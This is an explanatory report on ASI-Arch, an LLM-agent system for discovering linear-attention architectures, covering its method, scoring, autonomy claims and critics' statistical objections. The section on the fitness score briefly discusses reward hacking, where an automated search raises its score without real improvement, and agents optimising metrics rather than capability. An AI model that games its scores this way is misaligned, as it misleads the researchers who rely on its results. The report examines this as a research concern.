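# ASI-Arch: the 2025 claim of autonomous AI architecture discovery and its critics

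## What is ASI-Arch, and what did its authors claim?

ASI-Arch is a software system in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, design new neural networks. The models work as agents, each with a task and the tools to carry it out. Together they propose a design, write its code, train a small network that uses it, and analyse the result before trying again. They are searching for an architecture, the pattern of operations and connections that a network has before training sets its numerical weights. ASI-Arch searched within linear attention, a family of architectures that process long texts with less computation than the design most chatbots use.

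The Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR), part of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, built the system. The paper has seven authors. Weixian Xu, Yixiu Liu and Yang Nan share first authorship, and Pengfei Liu is the corresponding author. Another author, Zhen Qin, works at TapTap, a Chinese games company. On a personal project page, *ASI-Arch*, Xu describes building the core pipeline and running most of the experiments on the smallest models, and says other team members wrote the testing framework and the database.

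Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of the paper on 24 July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The title refers to the program with which Google DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On 8 October 2026 they posted a revision, retitled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, which lowered the count of successful designs from 106 to 105. The lower count had already appeared in March 2026, when *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reported the same 1,773 rounds of search and 105 designs. *ASI-Evolve* presented this search as one of three applications of a more general system, which was also used to select training data and design learning algorithms. Five of the seven ASI-Arch authors also co-wrote that paper.

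### Why attention is expensive

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In the standard architecture, the transformer, information passes from earlier tokens to later ones through an operation called attention. For each token t the network computes three vectors (lists of numbers). The key kₜ is a kind of label, the value vₜ is the content that goes with the label, and the query qₜ is what the network matches against the labels of the text so far. The match is a dot product: multiply the two vectors component by component and add up. Attention then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

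oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ = exp(kᵢ·qₜ) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·qₜ), and i and j run from 1 to t.

The first token needs one comparison and the hundredth needs a hundred, so a text of L tokens needs 1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2 comparisons. A text of 1,000 tokens needs 500,500, and one of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001,000, about four times as many. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, attribute the quadratic growth in training compute to these pairwise comparisons. Memory use also grows with each token during text generation, because the model has to keep the key and value of every earlier token.

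Better engineering can make attention faster, but the amount of computation still grows with the square of the input's length. In *The End of Transformers?*, a survey of alternatives to attention, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) report speed-ups of two to four times from FlashAttention, a method that arranges the computation around the graphics processor's memory.

Linear attention removes the square. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential in the formula with a plain dot product of transformed keys and queries. That looks like a small change, but without the exponential the sum can be regrouped. In the simplified form that later work often uses, with the transformation and the denominator left out:

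oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·qₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ = Sₜqₜ

On the left, the network compares the query with every key and then adds up values. On the right, it has already summed the products vᵢkᵢᵀ into a single matrix S, which it multiplies by the query. (kᵀ is the key written as a row, so vkᵀ is a matrix of every component of the value times every component of the key.) Each new token adds one more product, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and then the model can discard that token's key and value. S stays the same size however long the text is, so the work per token is constant and the total grows in proportion to the length of the text.

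Katharopoulos and colleagues reported generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences, with performance similar to that of ordinary transformers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* that early variants of linear attention generally did worse than ordinary attention on language. Even the better recent variants lag on tasks that require recalling a detail from earlier in the text. Some developers therefore combine the two kinds of attention. The MiniMax-01 models, which Fichtl and colleagues describe, use a form of linear attention in most layers and ordinary attention in every eighth.

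### DeltaNet and its relatives

The trouble with recall has a fairly simple source. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out that a matrix of fixed size can hold only so many separate entries. Two entries stay separate if their keys are at right angles to each other, because the dot product of such keys is zero, and in a space of d dimensions no more than d vectors can all be at right angles. Beyond that number a query returns a mixture. Pure addition also gives the network no way to take anything out. Their remedy was to replace the additive update with the delta rule, an error-correcting procedure that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The resulting architecture is DeltaNet:

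Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ) + bₜvₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and bₜ is the writing strength, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. The formula is easier to read when rearranged as Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + bₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ. Here Sₜ₋₁kₜ is the value the matrix currently returns for the key kₜ, and the term in brackets is the difference between the new value and that old one. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review of this line of work, stresses that the rule writes only this difference, the "delta". The matrix therefore doesn't change if it already returns the right value.

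For example, suppose keys have two components and values are single numbers, so S is a row of two numbers. S starts at [0 0], and b is 1. The text describes a meeting at 5 in room 2. The key for the hour is (1, 0), and the key for the room is (0, 1). After both entries, S is [5 2] under both plain linear attention and DeltaNet. Later in the text, the meeting moves to 8, so the key (1, 0) appears again with the value 8.

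Plain linear attention adds the 8 to the stored 5, which gives [13 2]. A query for the hour then returns 13, which appears nowhere in the text. In DeltaNet, the factor I − kkᵀ first clears the entry under (1, 0), leaving [0 2], and the second term then writes the 8, giving [8 2]. A query for the hour returns 8, and the room is still 2. With b at 0.5, the result would be [6.5 2], halfway between old and new, and with b at 0 the matrix would not change.

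The overwriting is this clean only because the two keys have length one and are at right angles. A third fact needs a key that overlaps with at least one of them. If the network stores 3 under the key (0.6, 0.8), S becomes [5.96 −0.72]. The new fact reads back correctly as 3, but the hour changes from 8 to 5.96 and the room from 2 to −0.72. The delta rule therefore lets a network correct its memory without increasing how much the memory can hold.

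For some years DeltaNet was slow to train, because the 2021 training method processed text one token at a time, and graphics processors are fast only when they do many things at once. Yang and colleagues rewrote the update so that training could proceed in chunks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens, with most of the work inside a chunk done in parallel. This let them train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 100 billion tokens, and it outperformed two other linear-time designs, Mamba and GLA. ASI-Arch starts from this version of DeltaNet and scores its candidates against it.

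The ASI-Arch paper also uses two stronger human designs as comparisons. Mamba2, from Dao and Gu, keeps the additive update but multiplies the whole matrix at each step by a number aₜ between 0 and 1, so everything stored fades equally: Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ. In the meeting example, fading the old hour would have weakened the room number just as much. Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) introduced in *Gated Delta Networks*, puts the fading factor into the delta rule, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(aₜ(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ)) + bₜvₜkₜᵀ, so it can either wipe the matrix (aₜ near 0) or edit a single entry (aₜ near 1).

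The two mechanisms seem to help with different things. In tests of models with 1.3 billion parameters, the same authors hid an item in a long text and asked for it back. When the item was a pass-key in about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8% and Mamba2 30.4%. In a different version of the test, where the item was a number in about 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 18.6% and Mamba2 56.2%. Gated DeltaNet scored above 91% on both. Human researchers have since continued to refine the rule, for instance in *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026).

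### From architecture search to "automated innovation"

Each of these steps changed a term or two in a short formula, and a computer might be able to try such changes by itself. Researchers have worked on this idea for about a decade under the name neural architecture search. In an early example, *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one network to generate descriptions of others. They trained each described network, measured its accuracy on held-out data, and used that accuracy as the reward for the generating network, so that it became more likely to describe accurate networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of image recognition, the best result had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best model of a similar kind. The method also produced a component for processing text that outperformed the LSTM, the widely used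 human-designed one.

A 2018 survey, *Neural Architecture Search*, divides such methods into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating how well a candidate performs. The search space is the part that matters for ASI-Arch. A 2023 survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search*, defines it as the set of all architectures the algorithm may select. This set can be enormous, even unbounded, but people define it in advance, usually by choosing the building blocks and how they may combine.

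Xu and colleagues present ASI-Arch as a break with older methods, which, in the words of the revision, act "as a selection algorithm rather than a creative agent". In both versions of the paper, they describe a shift from "automated optimization", which means picking the best option from a space defined by humans, to "automated innovation", which means coming up with the options as well. ASI-Arch's language models write the program code of a new layer without being limited to a fixed set of blocks, so they can propose any design they can express as working code.

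People still defined the task. Xu and colleagues write in *ASI-Evolve* that the system had to use DeltaNet as the baseline, keep computation growing more slowly than the square of the text length, compute in chunks so that training could run in parallel, and produce complete code that fit into an existing codebase.

### The claims of the first version

The authors wanted to remove a bottleneck they see in AI research. According to the first version, the abilities of AI systems grow exponentially while the pace of research on them grows only linearly, because human cognitive capacity limits it. The revision says that experts typically need months to design a single state-of-the-art architecture. *ASI-Evolve* gives three reasons for the bottleneck. Researchers can pursue only a few hypotheses at once, experiments need a great deal of manual attention, and much of what people learn from them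 is hard to pass on to others. If a machine could do this work, progress would depend on the supply of computing power and much less on the supply of researchers.

In the first version the authors say that ASI-Arch achieved this for architecture design. They make five claims:

- The system was fully autonomous. Over 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) it formed the hypotheses, wrote the code, and trained and tested the networks without human intervention.
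- It discovered 106 state-of-the-art linear-attention architectures. "State of the art" here means better than the chosen linear-attention baselines in the authors' own tests, on models of about 340 million parameters.
- The new architectures reveal design principles beyond human intuition, much as AlphaGo found moves that human players had not considered.
- The work establishes the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery, in which the number of discoveries rises predictably with the computing power spent on the search.
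- ASI-Arch is the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that surpasses the best humans, and the first three letters of the system's name stand for it.

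## How does the system search for new designs?

The first version of *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch's search as a repeated cycle run by three language-model agents. A Researcher proposes a design and writes its code, an Engineer trains and tests it, and an Analyzer interprets the result for later rounds. The agents use two OpenAI models: o3, which reasons at length before it answers, for harder judgements, and the faster GPT-4.1 for quick or routine work.

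### One cycle

Every finished experiment goes into a database with its code, results and analysis. The 50 highest-scoring designs form a candidate pool. To start a cycle, the system draws one design at random from the top 10 as the parent, which the Researcher will modify, and four from ranks 11 to 50 as references. A language model writes new summaries of these five records each cycle, so the same experiment rarely reaches the Researcher in the same words. The authors hope this makes the proposals more varied.

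The Researcher, which runs on both o3 and GPT-4.1, writes a motivation (what to change and why) and then the code. Liu and colleagues gave both jobs to one agent because a separate programmer who saw only a short description of the idea might build something else. The new layer has to accept and return data in the same format as DeltaNet.

Before training, the system looks up the five past motivations closest in meaning to the new one, and a language model decides whether the idea is a repeat. If it is, the Researcher tries again with a prompt that suggests borrowing from fields such as graph theory, signal processing or physics. Next, o3 checks the code for excessive computation and for errors that would let the network see the words it is supposed to predict, and it can fix these faults itself. The authors told it to be lenient about whether the idea makes sense, since unusual designs sometimes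 work.

The Engineer then trains a network of about 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens and tests it on 500 questions per benchmark. If training crashes, GPT-4.1 reads the error log, edits the code and restarts training until a run succeeds. The system also stops runs that take far longer than comparable runs. It discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because the authors treat a gain that large as a sign that the network had access to the answers.

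Finally, the Analyzer (o3) compares the results with those of the baselines, the parent and the siblings (other designs derived from the same parent). The authors intend this as a substitute for an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. The comparison takes less computation but is less precise, because siblings can differ in several ways at once. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), which combines language models with conventional search, makes the related point that a language model's proposals are close to independent samples and don't systematically test how design choices interact.

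The system also uses the Analyzer's account of what went wrong to search a collection of notes on earlier research. The authors selected nearly 100 human papers on linear attention, and a language model extracted one to three notes from each paper. Each note records a problem, a solution and its historical context. The system adds the three notes that best fit the new design's weaknesses to the design's record, and a Researcher that later draws this record reads them too.

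Many cycles run in parallel. The candidate pool stays fixed for the first 200 designs to keep early successes from dominating it. After that, it changes once every 50 new designs.

### The fitness score

A design's rank in the pool depends on its fitness score:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(loss gain) + σ(benchmark gain) + judge]

Both gains are relative to DeltaNet. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a gain of zero to 0.5. The judge is another language model, which rates the design from 1 to 10 based on its novelty, complexity, efficiency and measured performance. The authors fixed DeltaNet's rating at 5 and that of Gated DeltaNet, the stronger human design, at 10. The formula converts a rating s to (s − 1)/9, which also lies between 0 and 1.

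Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design's loss gain becomes 0.7 after the sigmoid, its benchmark gain becomes 0.6, and the judge gives it an 8. The judge's term is 7/9, or about 0.78, so the fitness is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.78)/3, or about 0.69. DeltaNet would get (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44)/3, or about 0.48.

The sigmoid is steep near zero and flattens as gains grow. Going from x = 1 to x = 2 raises σ from 0.73 to 0.88, which adds 0.05 to the fitness. Going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98, which adds 0.01. Each extra point from the judge always adds 0.037. Early in the search, a better loss can therefore outweigh a point from the judge, but once the leading designs reach the flat part of the curve, the same improvement is worth only about a quarter of a point.

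Liu and colleagues argue that a search that rewards only numbers invites reward hacking, where a system raises its score without producing anything better. They therefore use a sigmoid to limit what any single metric can contribute, and a judge to assess qualities that the metrics miss. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu and colleagues describe the intended sequence as benchmark-driven exploration followed by "broader subjective refinement".

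One objection is that the late search then optimises for a language model's taste. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post that the forum LessWrong rejected for insufficient quality, makes the case well, arguing that such a judge may reward a persuasive explanation and that the paper doesn't show that the judge is calibrated or that raters agree. The judge's scale is another reason for doubt, because it puts Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet five points apart even though their training losses at 20 million parameters, 4.5678 and 4.5749, differ by less than 0.2%. The gap mostly reflects the human authors' opinion of the two designs.

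The raw results suggest that the judge's preferences did not override performance. After the fitness score had levelled off, the average loss of the 50 leading designs kept falling and their average benchmark score kept rising. The loss is the better evidence, because networks this small do little better than guessing on many of the benchmarks. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, DeltaNet scored 50.4% and Gated DeltaNet 45.6%. With 500 questions, chance alone moves such a score by about two points either way. A pool that keeps the best of many noisy scores will show a rising average even if the designs don't improve.

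*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), which describes a similar project, warns of the same risk: agents may "optimize evaluation metrics without improving broader capabilities".

### From 1,773 designs to five

The search at 20 million parameters was a first screening. The system then retrained some of the designs at 340 million parameters, again on 1 billion tokens, and the authors chose five of the successful ones for longer training. The two versions of the paper describe the middle of this process differently.

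| Stage | First version (2025) | Revision (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Explored at 20 million parameters | 1,773 | 1,773 |
| Passed the first screening | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Retrained at 340 million parameters | about 400 | about 150 |
| Counted as state of the art | 106 | 105 |
| Finalists | 5, at 340 million parameters | 5, at 1.3 billion parameters |

Changing the number of retrained designs from 400 to 150 raises the success rate from about one in four to 70%, which would make the small-scale screening a much better predictor of success at the larger scale. The revision doesn't explain the new figure. According to the first version, this stage took 10,000 GPU hours, which is 25 hours per design for 400 designs or 67 hours for 150. Both are possible, so the computing budget doesn't show which number is correct.

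The revision's table of designs omits SpectralContextMixer, which probably explains why the number of successful designs fell from 106 to 105. The first version listed the design with a loss of 5.1512 at 20 million parameters, much worse than DeltaNet's 4.5749. However, the table in that version showed the difference from Gated DeltaNet with a minus sign, as if it were an improvement. By the paper's own rule, the design should have failed the first screening.

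The meaning of the 1,350 figure is also unclear. In the first version, it is the number of designs that beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks, so 76% of all attempts would have improved on the baseline. *ASI-Evolve* instead reports that the system "generated 1,350 candidates across 1,773 exploration rounds". On that reading, the other 423 rounds may have produced no candidate, and the figure is little evidence of quality. According to the first version, the researchers dropped designs with excessive complexity or too many parameters before retraining, which explains at least part of the fall from 1,350 to 400.

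The choice of finalists involved judgement too. The first version calls the five "top-performing", while *ASI-Evolve* calls them "representative" of diverse design philosophies. The second description fits better, because the authors did not select OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter even though it had a lower loss and a higher average score (44.58) than the finalist ContentSharpRouter (43.42) in the first version's results at 340 million parameters.

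### How autonomous was it?

The first version describes the system as "fully autonomous" in its abstract and "highly autonomous" in its list of contributions. The second phrase is more accurate. Within a cycle, the agents do seem to work alone: they propose, program, debug, train and interpret without asking anyone. People had decided nearly everything around the cycle. They supplied

- the starting model and its code, and the human designs for comparison;
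- the papers in the literature base;
- the training data, training settings and benchmarks;
- the fitness formula and the anchors of the judge's scale;
- the thresholds, such as the 10% limit on loss and the size of the candidate pool;
- the prompts, which run to many pages and cover points as specific as which function to use for reshaping data.

People also chose the finalists. On the project page, Xu claims to have "conducted and completed" most of the experiments at 20 million parameters. This could mean only that Xu started the program and kept it running, but neither the page nor the first version of the paper records how often someone had to step in.

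People chose the problem and defined success, and the system searched for solutions under those terms. The agents' part was still not trivial, since human research groups also work within a field, a budget and a set of accepted tests.

### Where the ideas came from

Liu and colleagues also tried to measure how much the system relied on human research. A language model read every motivation and identified the components that the Researcher proposed to change, about 5,000 in all. A language model then assigned each one to its most likely source: the human literature base, the system's analysis of its own experiments, or an original idea.

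| Source of the idea | All designs | Model gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Human literature | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The model gallery is the set of designs that the paper counts as state of the art. These designs drew more on the system's own experiments than the other designs did, and the paper's first version treats this as proof that breakthroughs require learning from experience as well as reusing existing knowledge. The difference doesn't prove this, because later designs have more past experiments to draw on. If more of the gallery comes from late in the search, its designs would draw more on experiments even if doing so didn't improve them. *ASI-Evolve* reports that 78% of the high-performing designs from the second half of the search built on designs from before round 900.

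The classification is only moderately reliable. The classifying model had to infer each idea's source from the text, and the sources overlap because the system stores notes from human papers in the same records as its own analyses. "Original" is the least certain label. The training text for o3 and GPT-4.1 very likely included papers on neural networks that are not in the literature base, so an idea that looks original may have come from that training text. The numbers are also small, since a gallery with a proportional share of the 5,000 components would have about 300, and 6.6% of that is about 20 ideas.

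Even so, the broad result is plausible because it agrees with a simpler count of the components in each design. The system used familiar components, such as gates and convolutions, much more often than unfamiliar ones, and designs in the gallery relied on them more than the other designs did. The successful designs were mostly new combinations of known parts.

### Can the search be repeated?

The first version reported a single search and did not test what each part of the system contributed. The authors said such tests would have cost too much. *ASI-Evolve* later tested its more general system on a puzzle: fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The base of human knowledge mainly sped up early progress, while the method of choosing past attempts affected how long the improvement continued. It is uncertain whether these results carry over to architecture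 design, since a circle arrangement takes almost no time to check and a network takes hours to train.

In the revision, Liu and colleagues returned to architecture design and ran the search twice more with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, collecting 120 results each time. They tracked the best score so far in each run and compared the areas under the two curves. The area is larger when a run reaches high scores sooner. The two areas differed by only 0.45%.

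This shows that the loop can run on a model from another developer and follow a similar course twice. It is weaker evidence of repeatable discovery than the small percentage suggests. The scores in these runs are the sum of the three fitness terms, not divided by three, so a design no better than DeltaNet would get about 1.44 out of 3, and that baseline accounts for much of the area. In the first rerun, the best score did not change between result 20 and result 100. Two runs that reach similar scores early and then stall will have nearly equal areas. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* found that a language model proposing designs by itself also made quick gains and then stalled, and that a conventional search starting from that point made further progress.

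The reruns also leave the headline count of 105 or 106 state-of-the-art designs untested. They reproduce only a curve of scores, which include the judge's opinion. Checking the count would take a far longer search and the retraining at 340 million parameters.

Another test in the revision uses a literature base that AI compiled. This is relevant to the system's autonomy because it removes one task that people had done. People still wrote the underlying papers, and the authors still provided the baselines, scoring and thresholds.

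The revision also compares ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, an open-source system that uses language models to improve programs over many rounds. Of ASI-Arch's designs, 37.4% were usable, against 8.3% of OpenEvolve's. The checking and debugging agents probably explain much of the gap, since the authors wrote their instructions for exactly this kind of code. A higher share of usable designs makes a search more efficient, but it doesn't make the best design better. OpenEvolve's 8.3% corresponds to 10 designs out of 120, the length of the reruns, but no whole number out of 120 gives 37.4%, so the two percentages may have different denominators.

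Independent repetition would be more convincing than any of these tests, and the published code makes it possible in principle. The repository's introduction, also titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, explains how to set up the database and the literature service and how to start a cycle with one command. A single cycle takes little compute, since the original search averaged under six GPU hours per small design, but the whole search took 20,000 GPU hours. No outside user appears to have published an account of running it.

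## Are the discovered designs better than human ones?

No replication has been published, so the case for the designs rests on the authors' own tests. The most thorough of these compare the five finalists with DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2.

### What the finalists have in common

All five finalists keep DeltaNet's memory matrix and add parallel paths that process the same text in different ways. Learned gates set how much each path contributes to the output. A typical added path is a filter that takes a weighted sum of recent tokens. This filter can handle nearby words, which may leave more of the matrix's limited capacity for facts from further back.

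PathGateFusionNet mixes its paths in two stages. For each token, it first divides the output between copying the token's own information straight through and processing the context. It then divides the context's share among a short-range path, a long-range path and the delta-rule memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying gets 0.2 and context 0.8, and that the second stage splits the context 50/25/25. The output is then

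0.2 × copy + 0.4 × short-range + 0.2 × long-range + 0.2 × delta rule

The shares always add up to one, so a larger share for one path means less for the others. FusionGatedFIRNet instead gives each path its own gate between 0 and 1, so the network can open the local path and the memory fully at the same time. It also has a retention setting for each head (a layer has several heads, each with its own memory matrix), which controls how long the stored entries last. The fading factor in the human-designed Gated DeltaNet does much the same job.

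The other three finalists vary the gates. ContentSharpRouter learns how decisively to choose between paths, HierGateNet guarantees important paths a minimum share, and AdaMultiPathGateNet combines separate gate signals for tokens, heads and the whole layer.

### The scores

In the first version, the authors trained the finalists at 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on eight benchmarks. PathGateFusionNet scored 48.51, Mamba2 47.84, Gated DeltaNet 47.32 and DeltaNet 46.54.

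PathGateFusionNet beat DeltaNet by an average of 1.97 points across eight benchmarks, but about half of that lead comes from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about short passages. Its 8.35-point lead on BoolQ adds 1.04 points to the average. On the other seven benchmarks, its average lead was 1.06 points.

BoolQ is a poor test for networks this weak. About 62% of its answers are yes, so always answering yes scores 62% and always answering no scores 38%. In the search at 20 million parameters, DeltaNet scored 36% and Gated DeltaNet 37%. A large gain could therefore mean just that a network has switched from usually answering no to usually answering yes.

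For the revision, Xu and colleagues retrained the finalists at 1.3 billion parameters and added six benchmarks that the search had not used. The last column below shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how uncertain a network is about each next word, so lower is better.

| Design | All 14 benchmarks | 8 used in the search | 6 new | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 52.01 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 15.77 |
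| HierGateNet | 51.79 | 56.59 | 45.40 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 51.61 | 56.44 | 45.19 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 51.48 | 56.62 | 44.63 | 16.18 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 16.66 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 51.11 | 55.74 | 44.93 | 16.26 |
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 16.84 |

The revision's abstract says that the best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, improves on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does. The two gains are 0.97 and 0.34 points, so the ratio is correct, but it makes FusionGatedFIRNet's 0.63-point lead over Mamba2 sound large. Because Mamba2's gain is so small, raising its score by just 0.2 points would reduce the ratio from 2.9 to 1.8. The first version's scores give a ratio of 1.5.

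PathGateFusionNet leads Mamba2 by only 0.1 points in this test, and AdaMultiPathGateNet trails Mamba2. The other hundred designs in the gallery have no published comparison with Mamba2, since the authors compared them only with DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet.

It is also unclear how long these networks trained. The revision gives 15 billion tokens, which matches its number of training steps and batch size. *ASI-Evolve*, by Xu and colleagues, reports the same scores but gives 100 billion. The perplexities fit the larger number better. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, a Gated DeltaNet of about the same size reached 16.27 after 100 billion tokens from the same collection of web text, close to the 16.84 here. With only 15 billion tokens, it would normally do clearly worse.

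### Could the lead be chance?

A benchmark score estimates a network's accuracy from a limited number of questions. If the true accuracy is p, the score on n questions will typically be off by about √(p(1 − p)/n). In the search, p was 0.36 and n was 500, which gives an error of about 2.1 percentage points. Averaging seven benchmarks of this size divides the error by √7, to about 0.8 points.

At 20 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet averaged 36.60 on the seven benchmarks and DeltaNet averaged 36.23. The gap of 0.37 points is 13 questions out of 3,500, which is too small to distinguish the two designs reliably.

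Among 1,773 attempts, some designs will score well by luck. The revision lists every successful design's results at both 20 million and 340 million parameters, and the designs that scored high at the small size mostly lost their advantage at the larger one. The ten with the best benchmark scores at the small size averaged 43.5 at the larger size, and the nine with the worst averaged 43.4. HyenaMAFR led at the small size with 40.69 but had an unremarkable 43.38 at the larger. These are only the designs that passed the screening, and leaving out the failures weakens any correlation. Still, a high benchmark score at 20 million parameters seems to have been very little use for identifying which of the successful designs was best.

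Training loss carried over better from the small size to 340 million parameters. The ten designs with the lowest loss at the small size averaged 3.425 at the larger size, and the ten with the highest averaged 3.448.

Chance also enters through training, because a network starts from random weights and different starts give different results. Researchers usually measure this by training the same design several times with different random seeds. Neither version reports such repeats for the finalists or the baselines, but the revision contains some indirect evidence:

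- Two designs that share the name FusionGateX, and that the authors describe as similar, had almost identical losses at 340 million parameters but scored 43.37 and 42.48. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet at the same stage, 0.94 points.
- Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet swap places between the two final tests. On the same eight benchmarks, Gated DeltaNet leads by 0.78 points at 340 million parameters and trails by 0.67 at 1.3 billion. BoolQ accounts for more than the whole deficit.
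- DeltaNet's own loss at 20 million parameters is 4.5749 in the table of designs but 4.3861 in the comparison with OpenEvolve. More than half of the gallery had a higher loss than 4.3861 at that size. A change in software or settings could explain the difference, but the authors don't discuss it.

Reusing test questions adds a further bias. The search kept designs that did well on certain benchmarks, and the final test used the same ones, so luck that helped a design get selected could also raise its final score. *Building AI Research Teams* describes an example from a similar search. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, was 0.15 points ahead of the baseline on the sample of common-sense questions used during the search. On the full tests it was 0.31 points behind, though it kept its lead in predicting text and retrieving information.

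The six new benchmarks in the revision are the authors' best answer to this objection. The finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.29 points on these, compared with 0.77 on the benchmarks used in the search. Inflated scores from reuse would explain the smaller gain, but so would the small size of one new test, QA4MRE. It has only 120 questions, and all five finalists got one or two fewer right than DeltaNet. Without it, the average gain on the new benchmarks rises to 0.61 points. Reuse probably explains some of the finalists' lead, but not all of it.

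Losses and perplexities support the authors' claim more strongly. At 340 million parameters, every design in the revision's table has a lower training loss than both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. This is partly because the table lists only successful designs. But each loss comes from a batch of about 524,000 tokens, so it is far less noisy than a score on a few thousand benchmark questions, and the typical advantage over Gated DeltaNet is about 0.05. The networks saw only a small part of the available text, so they could not have lowered the loss much by memorising it. At 1.3 billion parameters, all five finalists also have lower perplexity on Wikipedia than all three human designs, although HierGateNet beats Mamba2 by only 0.01.

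The finalists probably predict text a little better than the baselines when both are trained on the same number of tokens. Neither final test covers retrieval from long texts, where linear attention is weakest and DeltaNet, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet differ most.

### Are the comparisons fair?

A network with more parameters usually reaches a lower loss on the same text. The first version's chart of parameter counts puts most candidates between 400 and 600 million, well above the nominal 340 million. According to the revision, these counts use a common reference configuration, so they may not match the sizes of the trained networks. Neither version gives exact sizes for the finalists and the baselines. The tests fixed the number of layers and their width, but extra paths and gates still add parameters. A size advantage could therefore explain part of the lower loss.

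The revision does report speed and memory at 1.3 billion parameters:

| Design | Training, tokens per second | Reading a prompt, tokens per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 5,063 | 23,162 | 11.4 GB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 4,959 | 22,413 | 11.5 GB |
| Mamba2 | 4,476 | 12,725 | 11.3 GB |
| Five finalists | 3,426–4,168 | 11,932–13,589 | 16.3–22.8 GB |

The finalists train 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, read prompts at little more than half its speed, and need 42 to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues say the training speeds are in "the same practical range" as the baselines. That is reasonable for the faster finalists compared with Mamba2, but generous compared with DeltaNet. The efficiency table identifies the finalists only by number. If the numbers follow the order of the results table, the slowest design is FusionGatedFIRNet, which had the best scores.

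A fairer test would give each design the same amount of computation. *Building AI Research Teams* does this by training designs on fewer tokens if they use more computation per token. In its tests at 150 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet trained on 15 billion tokens and its successor, Gated DeltaNet-2, on 13.5 billion. The project also rejects any candidate that takes more than 1.2 times as long per training step as its baseline. ASI-Arch's five finalists take 1.21 to 1.48 times as long per token as DeltaNet, so all of them would be rejected if DeltaNet were the baseline.

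Better code might remove some of the extra computing time. *ASI-Evolve* explains that the system designs the mechanism but can't write the specialised code that makes it fast on a graphics processor. It also acknowledges that the judge's penalty for computationally heavy designs doesn't guarantee that the results will match the speed of the best human ones. Until someone writes that code, or trains the human and discovered designs for equal time, a lead of about one point doesn't show that the discovered designs make better use of computing time.

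### Could the networks see the answers?

A programming error can let information from later words reach an earlier position, and the network then learns to copy the answer. Copying lowers its loss but doesn't help it write new text, because the later words don't exist yet.

The first version's safeguards were a language model's code review and the 10% limit on loss, which catches only large leaks. If an error revealed the next token at one position in every chunk of 64, and the network predicted that token perfectly, the average loss would fall by 1/64, or 1.6%. For Gated DeltaNet at 340 million parameters, this would reduce the loss from 3.477 to 3.422. A typical design in the gallery improves on Gated DeltaNet by about the same amount, so the loss would not distinguish a small leak from a better design.

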